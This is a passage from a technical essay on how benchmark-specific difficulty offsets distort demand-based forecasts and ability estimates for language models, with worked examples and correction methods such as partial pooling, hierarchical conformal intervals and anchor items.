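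Unknown offsets also make forecasts overconfident on average. If offsets have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.0, models will solve about 93% of the items forecast at 95% across many new benchmarks. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so a benchmark that is harder than expected lowers it more than one that is easier by the same amount raises it.

Benchmark-specific difficulty is less likely to overturn a forecast when the gap between ability and demand is large. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict failure because the second ability is two levels below the demand. If the log-odds of success fall by 1.2 per level, that gap alone implies an 8% chance of success. On a benchmark 1.0 log-odds easier than its demands imply, the chance would be 20%, so the model would still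 probably fail.

### Ability levels

An offset moves the point at which a model succeeds half the time. Let *a* be the model's ability in the absence of any offset, and let *s* be the fall in log-odds for each level of demand. On items at level *d* in a benchmark with offset δ,

log-odds of success = *s*(*a* − *d*) − δ

The estimated ability is the level at which the log-odds are zero:

estimated ability = *a* − δ/*s*

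With an offset of 0.6 and a slope of 1.2, the estimate is half a level too low, so a model with an ability of 4 appears to have an ability of 3.5. The same offset lowers the estimate by a full level if the slope is 0.6, and by a quarter of a level if it is 2.4. Ability estimates are therefore most sensitive to offsets on scales with flat curves.

Benchmark-specific difficulty matters for the strongest models, whose abilities lie above ADeLe's highest level. If such a model's success rate falls slowly as demand rises, a small offset in difficulty can greatly shift the demand level at which its estimated success is 50%, although the artificial data point at level 20 limits the shift.

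#### How a mix of benchmarks dilutes an offset

ADeLe estimates each ability from several benchmarks, which usually reduces the error. If a share *w* of the items at every level comes from the unusual benchmark and the others have no offset, the estimated ability falls by about *w*δ/*s*. With a quarter of the items affected, the estimate in the example falls by about 0.12 levels instead of 0.5.

The dilution is less reliable if the unusual benchmark supplies items at only some levels. Suppose it supplies all the items at levels 4 and 5 and none below. For the model with an ability of 4, the log-odds are still 1.2 at level 3, but at level 4 they are −0.6 instead of zero. A straight line between these values crosses zero at 3.67, so the model's estimated ability drops by a third of a level. If the benchmark supplied only the level-5 items, its offset would make the curve steeper but would barely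 move the point where the curve crosses 50%.

A benchmark's influence therefore depends on its share of the items near the model's ability in the slice for that dimension. Some of these slices are small. *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (ADeLe team, 2026) reports 1,030 items in the Volume slice, with 235 at level 3 and 48 at level 5. Attention and scan has 19 items at level 5. A benchmark that supplied 200 of the 235 items at Volume level 3 would largely determine the success rate there, even if it made up little more than 1% of the battery.

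One benchmark's offset can also affect several abilities, because the slices overlap. They contain about 50,000 entries for 16,108 items, so the average item counts towards about three abilities. For example, a strict grader on a benchmark of hard science questions may make a model appear to have three separate weaknesses, in scientific knowledge, logical reasoning and critical thinking.

### Rankings of models

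A shared offset lowers every model's log-odds of success on a benchmark by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the models rank on those items. It is therefore less of a problem when choosing between two models for a task, another use that Zhou and colleagues suggest, than when deciding whether either model is good enough.

An offset doesn't shift all the abilities that ADeLe reports by exactly the same amount, because each ability is the area under a curve that starts at level 0. With a slope of 1.2, an offset of 0.6 lowers the reported ability by 0.49 for a model with a 50% point at level 4, but by only 0.35 for a model with a 50% point at level 1. The two models stay in the same order, but the gap between them shrinks slightly.

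If two models take different benchmarks, the error in the estimated gap between their abilities is the difference between the benchmarks' offsets, divided by the slope. If the offsets are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the slope is 1.2, this error has a standard deviation of 0.59 levels. The table shows how often this error would put two models in the wrong order. The last column assumes that each model takes four benchmarks that the other does not.

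| True gap in ability | One benchmark each | Four benchmarks each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 levels | 34% | 20% |
| 0.5 levels | 20% | 4% |
| 1 level | 4% | Less than 0.1% |

The first column of results also applies to two models that take the same benchmark if their model-specific offsets are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.5. Hardy and colleagues estimate 0.52 for agent benchmarks, although demand ratings would probably explain part of that. Giving both models the same items removes the shared offset but not the model-specific ones.

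Averaging over more benchmarks reduces the error if the model-specific offsets are independent. With 20 equally weighted benchmarks, the error in the gap would then have a standard deviation of only 0.13 levels. But one model may have an advantage on all 20, for instance if its developer trained it on published test questions. This is possible because the offsets average zero across models on each benchmark but need not average zero across benchmarks for each model. An advantage of 0.6 on every benchmark would raise the model's estimated ability by half a level, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not correct this.

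#### Comparisons between abilities

A shared offset can also change the ranking of one model's abilities. Suppose a model has a true ability of 4 in both logical reasoning and social-science knowledge, but the benchmarks behind the logical-reasoning estimate are 0.6 levels harder than their demands imply. The model then seems about half a level weaker in logical reasoning than in social-science knowledge. Every other model shows the same apparent weakness, which could be mistaken for a general limit of language models.

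Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models did clearly better than other models on quantitative and logical reasoning. All the models answered the same items, so an offset common to all of them would not explain this difference, though an offset that favoured reasoning models as a group could.

Wrong answer keys, which lower strong models' log-odds the most, can also shrink the gaps between models. In the supplement to their *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues report that ability rose little from the second-largest to the largest model in both the Llama and the distilled DeepSeek families. They argue that abilities don't saturate like ordinary scores, which wrongly labelled questions can keep below 100%. However, the abilities are estimated from success rates that include those questions. If two models should solve 90% and 95% of the items at some level, the gap between them is 0.75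 in log-odds. With 10% of the answer keys wrong, they are marked correct on 81% and 85.5%, and the gap shrinks to 0.32. Wrong keys could therefore contribute to the apparent slowdown, although nobody has shown that they caused it.

### A trend across 21 models

A 2026 analysis plots ability against release date for 21 language models, using results from the ADeLe study and follow-up experiments. It combines the 18 dimensions into ten groups. For each group, it selects the models that scored at least as high as every model released by then and fits a straight line to their abilities. The line fits well for every group except attention and scan. In all ten groups, both the line and at least one model had passed level 5.

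All 21 models took the same battery, so a shared offset would lower the whole trend line but barely change its slope. The main conclusion, that abilities rose steadily, does not require the battery to be exactly as hard as its ratings imply, but the claim that the trend has passed level 5 does, because level 5 is a fixed point on the scale.

Model-specific offsets could change the slope if they correlate with release date. Most of the battery comes from papers published in 2024, so later models are more likely to have trained on its questions. If memorisation made the battery 0.6 easier for the latest models than for those released two years earlier, it would add half a level of apparent progress.

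#### From levels to months

Dividing an error in levels by the rate of progress converts it into time. This is easiest on the Volume scale, where each level above the lowest ones means ten times as much human working time. The analysis found that the trend on this scale was qualitatively consistent with METR's time horizons, which doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 23 months, so an error of half a level corresponds to just under 12 months of progress. If the doubling time were four months, it would correspond to less than seven months.

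The other scales have no natural unit of time, so converting levels to time has to use the observed trend in levels. If models gain one level per year on a scale, half a level is six months.

#### The student reference lines

The analysis also compares the models with students aged 13 and 14. The students took TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, instead of the ADeLe battery. Their reference lines are based on 183 TIMSS questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, which collected the data, used only text questions that the organisers had released from the 2003 and 2011 tests.

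Each student profile describes a virtual student who solves every question with an international success rate above a chosen threshold and fails all the others. A threshold of 20% represents a student at about the top 20%, and a second profile represents the median student. The analysis estimates these students' abilities in much the same way as those of the AI models, which was possible for seven of the ten groups. It concluded that language models passed the stronger student on all seven between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

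An offset in TIMSS would move the student lines but not the models' trend. If TIMSS questions are harder for students than battery questions with the same ratings, the lines are too low and the models appear to pass the students too early. Easier TIMSS questions would have the opposite effect.

Suppose 18% of students solve a question. The virtual student fails it, because 18% is below the threshold. If the question were 0.6 easier in log-odds, 29% of students would solve it, and so would the virtual student. The virtual student's ability is the level at which half the questions are above the threshold. With a slope of 1.2, a TIMSS offset of 0.6 lowers this ability estimate by half a level. If the true ability is at level 3, the analysis would place it at 2.5 and, at the Volume rate of progress, would predict that the models reach it about a year too early.

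The slope should be the students' own, and it may differ between scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales* estimates that each extra level divides the share of people who succeed by about 32 for Volume, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension. When few people succeed, this gives slopes of about 3.5 for Volume and 1.6 for knowledge. An offset of 0.6 would then move the human line by 0.17 levels on Volume, or about four months, and by 0.37 levels on knowledge. On comprehension, where the slope is close to zero, even a small offset could move the line a long way. These slopes are rough guides because they describe the world's population rather than the students, and depend partly on estimates from language models about that population.

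Nobody appears to have measured the offset, but several features of the comparison could create one:

- Guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, which is above the 20% threshold. The stronger virtual student would therefore pass a typical four-option question even if no real student knew the answer. This raises the line.
- TIMSS probably has lower average demands than the battery, which includes many graduate-level questions. Noisy ratings would then make the battery look harder and TIMSS look easier at equal ratings. With a reliability of 0.8 and a difference of one level in average demands, the models would appear 0.2 levels too weak relative to the students, or almost five months on Volume.
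- If the annotator that rated the TIMSS questions was stricter or more lenient than GPT-4o was for the battery, the line would move even if the questions were equally hard.

More TIMSS questions would not remove these errors. If item residuals have a standard deviation of 1 and all 183 questions are relevant to a scale, the residuals contribute a standard error of only 0.07 in log-odds. An unknown benchmark offset with a standard deviation of 0.5 contributes about seven times as much. The analysis's 95% intervals for the models' trend don't include uncertainty about an offset.

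A direct comparison would give models and students the same questions. *LLMs as Math Examinees*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a plan to test 300 language models on TIMSS and look for questions that function differently across groups of models. Comparing such results with students' results could remove the effect of any difficulty that TIMSS has for both groups, but not the effect of an advantage that only models have, such as having seen the released questions in training.

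### Newer models on newer benchmarks

Researchers can rarely measure a long-run trend by giving every model the same set of tests. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which researchers need harder ones. Builders of new benchmarks often keep questions that current models fail, which can make the benchmarks harder than their demands imply.

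Suppose an older model has an ability of 3 and takes a benchmark with no offset. A year later, a newer model with an ability of 4 takes a benchmark with an offset of 0.6. With a slope of 1.2, the offset lowers the newer model's estimated ability by 0.5, to 3.5, so the trend shows only half of the true progress. If each later benchmark is 0.6 harder than the one before at equal ratings, the trend will keep showing half. If the later benchmarks have the same offset of 0.6, only the first change of benchmark distorts the trend.

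Testing both models on the new benchmark can instead exaggerate the gap between them. Its builders selected questions that older models failed, so its offset is probably larger for those models. If the offset is 0.9 for the older model and 0.3 for the newer one, their estimated abilities are 2.25 and 3.75, a gap of 1.5 levels when the true gap is one.

Ho and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem because it treats a shared offset as part of a benchmark's difficulty. The ADeLe team criticises this approach because the scale depends on the choice of models and benchmarks, which changes every few months. ADeLe avoids that dependence but relies on its ratings meaning the same thing in every benchmark.

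Ho and colleagues' method can still give wrong estimates when a benchmark is unusually hard or easy for particular models. Suppose an older model has a capability of 1, and a new benchmark has a true difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. If the selection of questions makes the benchmark 0.5 harder for the older model, an estimate based on that model alone would put the difficulty at 2.5. A newer model with a capability of 3, for which the benchmark is not unusually hard, would then appear to have a capability of 3.5. The same benchmark could therefore make progress look too slow on a demand-based scale and too fast on one based on scores. Testing newer models on other benchmarks as well would reduce the second error.

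Switching benchmarks can also look like a change in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looks for acceleration in four measures, including its capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. Agreement between such measures is reassuring only if their errors are independent. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points to systematic biases in which kinds of benchmarks people create, and suggests that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may provide about three data points. If difficulty offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their average is 0.11 for 20 independent offsets but 0.29 for three.

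### Claims that survive an unknown offset

The table assumes offsets of about 0.5 to 1.0 in log-odds and a slope of about 1.2 per level.

| Claim | Effect of a shared offset | Effect of a model-specific offset |
|---|---|---|
| A model will score about 70% on a new benchmark | The score could be very different | The same |
| A model will fail an item two levels above its ability | The claim usually survives | The same |
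| A model's ability is exactly 4.0 | The estimate may be wrong by half a level or more, if the offset affects most of the items | The same |
| Model A is more able than model B, and both took the same items | The claim survives | A small gap may reverse |
| Model A is more able than model B, but they took different benchmarks | A small gap may reverse | A small gap may reverse |
| A model is better at logic than at social science | The order may reverse | The order may reverse |
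| Models have improved on a fixed battery | The claim survives | Memorisation may exaggerate the improvement |
| Models passed a group of students in a particular year | The date may be wrong by a year or so | The same |

Claims with larger margins are also more likely to hold. The claim that models passed good 13- and 14-year-old students by mid-2024 could easily be wrong by several months. It is safer to claim that models released two years after the estimated crossing are ahead of those students. At the Volume rate of progress, such models would be about one level above the line. With a slope of 1.2, TIMSS would have to be about 1.2 harder for students than battery questions with the same ratings to eliminate that lead. Even the safer claim covers only the abilities that these questions test. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab makes the same point about its expert baselines on Epoch's scale,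 where reaching expert level means matching experts' accuracy on particular sets of closed-ended questions.

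## How to correct predictions for benchmark-specific difficulty

The best correction depends on how much is known about the new benchmark. If no model has attempted it, an analyst can do little more than widen the forecast's range. Results on a few dozen items are enough to estimate the offset roughly. Better demand ratings can make the offset smaller, but they take more work.

### With no results from the new benchmark

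One approach is to estimate a fixed correction for each known benchmark. For example, the corrections might be 0.4 for SciBench and −0.3 for OmniMath. These improve forecasts for further questions from those two benchmarks, but a new chemistry benchmark has no correction. This gap can be easy to miss in statistical software, because a regression with a term for each benchmark usually treats one of them as the reference. Leaving out all the terms still produces a forecast, but it is the forecast for a benchmark exactly as hard as the reference. Changing the reference from OmniMath to SciBench would lower a forecast for the same new benchmark from 50% to 33%.

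The alternative is to treat offsets as random, with each benchmark's offset drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. The known benchmarks then provide an estimate of τ, which applies to the new benchmark as well. Estimated offsets vary more than true ones because each contains sampling error, so the analyst has to subtract that error:

τ² = variance of the estimated offsets − average squared standard error

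If the estimated offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 and standard errors of 0.3, τ is 0.4. Bayesian models such as the one Hardy and colleagues fitted to agent benchmarks estimate τ together with their other parameters, so their forecasts include the uncertainty about τ.

Adding and subtracting 2τ on the log-odds scale gives the range for the new benchmark. The forecast probability itself should also move towards 50%, because unknown offsets make confident forecasts fail more often than expected. The average success rate across many new benchmarks is approximately

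logistic(forecast log-odds / √(1 + πτ²/8))

With τ at 1, a forecast of 90% becomes 87%. With τ at 0.5, it becomes 89%.

The range can be narrower if the new benchmark comes from the same paper as benchmarks whose offsets are known. Suppose the offset variance of 0.25 consists of 0.20 between source papers and 0.05 between benchmarks from the same paper. For a seventh TimeBench benchmark, the other six would give a good estimate of the part of the offset that all seven share, so the remaining standard deviation would be about 0.22 instead of 0.5.

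#### Prediction intervals for grouped data

The random-offset method assumes a normal distribution, which is hard to check with 20 benchmarks. Conformal prediction avoids this assumption by using the sizes of past errors directly. The standard version requires interchangeable data points, but items from the same benchmark are more alike than items from different ones. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) extends the method to grouped data. Its running example is predicting the test score of a child from a classroom that was not in the study, which corresponds here to predicting performance on an item from a new benchmark.

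The procedure fits a predictor on some benchmarks and measures its errors on the others, called the calibration benchmarks. Each of the *K* calibration benchmarks has a weight of 1/(*K* + 1). The new benchmark has the remaining 1/(*K* + 1), and the procedure treats its unknown error as infinite. The interval extends above and below the forecast by the smallest error at which the accumulated weight reaches the desired coverage.

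Suppose the forecasts for ten calibration benchmarks missed the actual scores by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 11, 14 and 18 percentage points, and the forecast for a new benchmark is 60%. Each error has a weight of 1/11.

| Coverage | Error needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Ninth smallest, 14 points | 46% to 74% |
| 90% | Largest, 18 points | 42% to 78% |
| 95% | Infinite | 0% to 100% |

A 95% interval is uninformative here because ten errors have a total weight of only 91%. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration benchmarks, and a finite 90% interval requires at least nine. ADeLe has 20 benchmarks, so a 95% interval would leave only one for fitting the predictor. If the groups are its nine source papers instead, even a 90% interval would leave no papers for fitting. Lee and colleagues also describe versions that do not split the data this way.

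The method can also forecast the success rate on a single task. It then divides each benchmark's weight equally among its tasks, so the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro together count as much as a benchmark with one task.

The guarantee depends on the groups being exchangeable, meaning that the new benchmark could just as well have been any of the old ones. A benchmark whose builders kept only questions that models failed doesn't meet this condition if the old benchmarks had no such filter. Neither does a test of web browsing if the old benchmarks are all written exams. The guarantee is also an average over benchmarks, so 90% intervals could cover nearly all general-knowledge benchmarks but miss most chemistry ones.

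### With a few results from the new benchmark

The analyst can estimate the offset directly by running the model on a sample of the new benchmark's items, called anchor items, and measuring how far the results differ from the forecasts. The analyst then applies the same correction to the forecasts for the remaining items.

Suppose a new chemistry benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the demand ratings imply a 50% chance of success on each. The model attempts 50 of them and solves 18, or 36%. The log-odds of 36% are −0.58, so the estimated offset is 0.58. Its standard error, before allowing for item residuals, is

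1 / √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.28

An offset of 0.58 is therefore plausible, but some of it may be bad luck. Partial pooling allows for this by pulling the estimate towards zero, the average offset:

share of the estimate to keep = τ² / (τ² + standard error²)

With τ at 0.5, the share is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.08), or 76%. The corrected offset is 0.44, and the forecast for the other 950 questions falls from 50% to 39%. The test halves the uncertainty about the offset, from a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.25.

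Item residuals make the estimate less precise. If they have a standard deviation of 1, the questions' chances of success spread out around 50%, and each answer provides less information about the offset. This raises the sampling variance from 0.080 to about 0.097. The 50 anchors may also be harder or easier than the rest of the benchmark by chance, which adds 1²/50, or 0.020. The standard error becomes 0.34, and partial pooling keeps 68% of the estimate instead of 76%. The forecast becomes 40%, with a remaining standard deviation of 0.28. Restoring the original precision would take about 73 anchors.

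| Anchors | Standard error without residuals | Share kept | Standard error with residuals | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 38% | 0.76 | 30% |
| 25 | 0.40 | 61% | 0.48 | 52% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 76% | 0.34 | 68% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 86% | 0.24 | 81% |
| 200 | 0.14 | 93% | 0.17 | 90% |
| 500 | 0.09 | 97% | 0.11 | 96% |

These figures are for items near 50% success. Easy items are much less informative, because a small difference in difficulty barely changes the score of a model that solves nearly all of them. With 50 anchors at a forecast success rate of 95%, the standard error is 0.65 even without item residuals.

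Uncertainty about τ matters most when there are few anchors. In the earlier example with 20 benchmarks, τ could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.58. With 50 anchors and item residuals, the share to keep would be 44% at the lower value and 74% at the higher one. With 500 anchors, the shares would be 89% and 97%.

Fifty anchors are usually too few to correct the slope as well. If the forecasts' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 0.37, even without item residuals. An error that large makes a slope of 1.3 indistinguishable from the expected slope of 1. A cautious analyst would keep the slope at 1 or pull the estimate strongly towards 1.

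Hardy and colleagues provide some evidence that partial pooling helps on unfamiliar benchmarks. They ranked AI models by general ability, using a statistical model with partially pooled effects for benchmarks, tasks and scaffolds, and compared this ranking with results on four outside agent benchmarks. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, averaged 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a ranking by plain average scores. However, each comparison included only six to 20 AI models, and none of the four differences was statistically clear on its own. The test also concerned rankings, so it provides little evidence about forecasts of absolute scores.

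#### Why the anchors must be a random sample

The correction assumes that the rest of the benchmark behaves like the anchors, so the anchors have to be typical of it. Suppose half of the chemistry questions are multiple-choice with no offset, and the other half are open-ended and 0.8 harder than their demands imply because the grader is strict. An analyst who tests only multiple-choice questions, which are quicker to grade, will find no offset and keep the forecast of 50%, although the true success rate is just over 40%. Testing 500 multiple-choice questions instead of 50 would make the analyst more confident in the forecast without correcting the error.

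Publicly released sample questions are also poor anchors, since models may have trained on them. The first 50 questions in a file are poor anchors too, because they may all cover one topic. Removing anchors with wrong answer keys can also cause an error. If the other 950 questions include wrong keys, the anchors need to include the same proportion of them to forecast the recorded score. In a matched comparison between benchmarks, however, carefully checked answers are an advantage.

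To choose a sample, an analyst can divide the benchmark's items into bands by forecast and draw at random within each band, taking more items from the bands near 50%. Weighting each band by its share of the benchmark then keeps the sample representative.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) states the same requirement explicitly. It extends the intervals of Lee and colleagues to new groups with a few early results, assuming that early and later results are independent draws from the same distribution. The original method can't use early results, because a new group with a fixed number of observations is not interchangeable with the complete old groups.

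Mallick and colleagues restore the symmetry by randomly choosing a donor, which is an old group with more observations than the new group has so far. They treat the new group as if it had the donor's size and leave the donor out of the calibration. Half of the early results adjust the forecast to the new group, and the other half join the calibration errors. Suppose a model has taken four subjects of a new benchmark and the donor has 14. Two subjects adjust the forecast, which leaves 12 places for calibration errors. Two of these errors are known and the other ten count as infinite, so the infinite part of the new benchmark's weight falls by a sixth. The gain is therefore small when there are few early results. Mallick and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and American income data, not on AI benchmarks.

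#### Results from other models

For a single AI model, anchors estimate the sum of the benchmark offset δ_b and the model-specific offset γ_mb. If each offset has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the sum is 0.71. Item-level results from many other models can provide a precise estimate of δ_b, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 before the model attempts any items, but only the model's own results can reduce it further.

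Testing more models does not make up for having few items. If 15 models answer the same 50 anchor items and item residuals have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the shared offset is about 0.16, even without any model-specific offsets.

### Better measurement of demands

Anchors correct for an offset without explaining it, so each new benchmark needs its own anchors. If better ratings capture the cause of the offset, they can improve forecasts for benchmarks that no model has attempted.

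#### Adding missing demands

A 2026 proposal for forecasting AI progress recommends rating tasks on several features instead of human completion time alone. Its candidates include the cost of the labour, the value of the result and the amount of help a person gives an AI model during the task. The reasoning is the same as for demand profiles. If a vague two-hour task is harder for a model than a clearly specified two-hour task, a forecast based on completion time also needs a measure of vagueness. Analysts can find other candidate features by looking at the kinds of tasks where forecasts fail most.

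The proposal's preferred single measure is the combined cost of human and AI labour. It suits long tasks, where few people now want to work without AI assistance, and it counts an expert's hour as worth more than a beginner's. However, AI labour of a given quality gets cheaper over time, so the same task's score would fall. Keeping a separate set of tasks for each period would limit the problem. Not every plausible feature works, since payment was only weakly related to difficulty in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs.

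Three 2026 papers on predicting difficulty report mixed results from adding extra features. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) tested four coding benchmarks for AI agents and found that information beyond the problem statement substantially improved predictions on all four, though the most useful kind varied by benchmark. These predictions were for new tasks from familiar benchmarks.

*Messier* (2026), a collection of agent results from several benchmarks, shows how much of this success can come from recognising the benchmark. A predictor using task instructions scored 0.484 for raw difficulty, barely above the 0.465 for a baseline that used each benchmark's average. With differences between benchmarks removed, the predictor scored 0.263 and the baseline −0.081. The instructions therefore help predict which tasks within a benchmark are harder, but add little to the benchmark's average when predicting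 raw difficulty.

The gains are smaller on unseen benchmarks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) leaves out each of 17 benchmarks in turn. Predictions from its full set of features had a rank correlation of only 0.225 with difficulty on the omitted benchmark. For predictions from numerical representations of the task text, the correlation fell from 0.107 with similar tasks in the training data to 0.017 without them.

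A new demand can only help if it varies within benchmarks. Suppose raters score web navigation at 4 for every item in one benchmark and 0 for all other items. The rating then only identifies the benchmark, so its estimated effect is that benchmark's offset. Learning how much each level matters would require navigation tasks at several levels in several benchmarks. Splitting existing demands more finely does not seem to help much either. When Zhou and colleagues merged ADeLe's dimensions into 11 broad ones, the average AUROC on held-out benchmarks was 0.745, compared with 0.747 with all 19 inputs.

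#### Anchoring levels to human success rates

Human results can be used to check demand levels without relying on AI models. If people find level 3 items much harder in one benchmark than in another, the ratings probably miss something. However, the human scale in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* depends on how well language models can extrapolate from the people who took a test to the world's population.

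Each prompt contains the question, the correct answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. In a check of the method, five language models were given the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked for the success rate of the full sample. Each request had 27 differently worded versions.

The estimates were good for ICAR, an open collection of reasoning tests, with average errors of about three to four percentage points, but on TIMSS the errors were about 12 to 16 points. At a true success rate of 50%, an error of 14 points is about 0.58 in log-odds, which is as large as many of the offsets the estimates would be used to correct. The TIMSS estimates also correlated with the true rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' own unadjusted rates. For tests like TIMSS, actual human results are much safer to use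 than extrapolated ones.

The resulting scales would not remove benchmark offsets by themselves. The conversion from levels to human success varies between dimensions but not between benchmarks, so two benchmarks that differ in difficulty at equal ratings would still differ after the conversion. Correcting the levels for each benchmark would require human results on a sample of its items. This correction would capture difficulties that people and AI models share, such as confusing wording, but not the effects of memorisation or a short output limit.

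#### Modelling rating error

Kelley's formula can remove false offsets before any model takes the new benchmark. It requires an estimate of the ratings' reliability in each benchmark, which the analyst could get by having several annotators independently rate a random sample of its items. The analyst then replaces each rating with the expected true demand, which would remove the false offset of 0.48 in the earlier example.

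The correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. If the analyst estimates the reliability at 0.9 when it is 0.8, half of the false offset remains. Annotators who share a bias will agree with each other, which makes the ratings look more reliable than they are. Zhou and colleagues expect ratings and grading to improve as language models do. That would make the correction less important, but it would not fix biases that the newer models share.

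#### Purer items and wider coverage

Zhou and colleagues propose adding more benchmarks to ADeLe, including some with "purer" items that make only a few demands. These make it easier to tell an offset from a wrongly estimated demand. If two benchmarks contain items that require only logical reasoning, a difference in performance at equal reasoning levels can't come from the predictor misjudging the effect of chemistry knowledge. Such items are rare in existing benchmarks, so test builders would have to write them, and the results might not apply to ordinary questions that combine several demands.

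There is also a plan to extend ADeLe's scales beyond level 5. Annotators would first use the current rubric, then rate only the items at 5+ on a second rubric that runs from 5 to 10+. This would separate items that now share the top rating despite very different demands, without changing any lower ratings. The wider range would also reduce the need to extrapolate, but it would not remove a new benchmark's own offset.

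### The objection that offsets hide real abilities

An offset term may absorb a real difference in ability that the rubrics missed. Suppose models A and B have identical ability profiles, and a new benchmark tests them on office tasks on websites. The ratings imply 60% success for both, but A solves 40% and B solves 60% because A is poor at navigating websites, a skill no rubric covers. An offset of 0.81 for A makes its forecasts accurate on further tasks from this benchmark, but the two profiles remain identical, so a company choosing a model to book travel online would see no reason to prefer B. On another benchmark of website tasks, the forecast for A would again be 60%, and A would again solve about 40%.

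As the objection says, a better forecast does not show that the ability estimates are correct. But leaving out the offset would not reveal A's weakness either, because the failures would lower A's estimated abilities on the demands that do have rubrics. With a slope of 1.2, an offset of 0.81 corresponds to 0.68 levels, so A might appear to be worse at logical reasoning when its only problem is navigation. An offset term at least keeps the unexplained gap visible, so other researchers can investigate it.

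Whether an offset counts as error depends on the purpose of the comparison, so it isn't necessarily a flaw in the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues make this point about scaffolds. If a scaffold suits a particular AI model, that advantage matters to a customer buying the two together, but it distorts a comparison of the models alone. Across their nine benchmarks, rankings had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 for model-scaffold combinations, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. Similarly, A's offset belongs in a forecast of its performance on websites but not in an estimate of its logical reasoning.

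Further tests can show whether an offset reflects an ability. If A scores lower than predicted on several website benchmarks with different authors and graders, navigation is a better explanation than a quirk of one benchmark. The case for navigation is stronger still if the offset shrinks once raters score the tasks' navigation demands and A's profile includes a navigation ability.

The objection is harder to answer when all the models share a weakness. If every model is poor at navigation, the benchmark gets a large shared offset, as it would if the grader were too strict. Having skilled people attempt the tasks can help separate the two explanations, because strict grading is unlikely to be the cause if the grader accepts their correct work. Until someone has run such checks, an ability profile should list large offsets as unexplained instead of subtracting them.

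### What a predictive claim should report

A forecast such as "the model will score 40%" is hard to judge without knowing whether it is based on demand ratings alone or also on results from the benchmark. The table shows what a fuller report could contain, using the chemistry example and additional invented details.

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| What the forecast is about | The share of the remaining 950 questions that the official grader will mark correct |
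| Test conditions | One attempt per question, no tools, an output limit of 16,000 tokens |
| Forecast from demand ratings alone | 50% |
| Results used for the correction | 18 of 50 questions solved, drawn at random from the full benchmark |
| Corrected forecast | 40%, with a 95% range of roughly 28% to 54% |
| Assumed spread of offsets | A standard deviation of 0.5, estimated from 20 benchmarks in nine source papers |
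| Assumed item residuals | A standard deviation of 1 |
| Past performance | The signed error for each held-out benchmark |
| Coverage | 85% of the questions have counterparts with similar demands in other benchmarks |
| Quality of the ratings | Agreement between two annotators on 80 questions from this benchmark |

The range should be for the quantity that matters to the user. A company that plans to process thousands of similar questions needs a range for the overall success rate. A doctor deciding whether to trust one answer needs the probability that the answer is correct, and item residuals matter much more for that probability than for an average.

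If the report also makes a claim about ability, it should give the ability estimate with and without the offset term. If a model's chemistry ability is estimated at 4.1 with the term and 3.7 without it, the 0.4-level gap shows how much the claim depends on whether the benchmark's extra difficulty is a fault of the test or a real weakness of the model.
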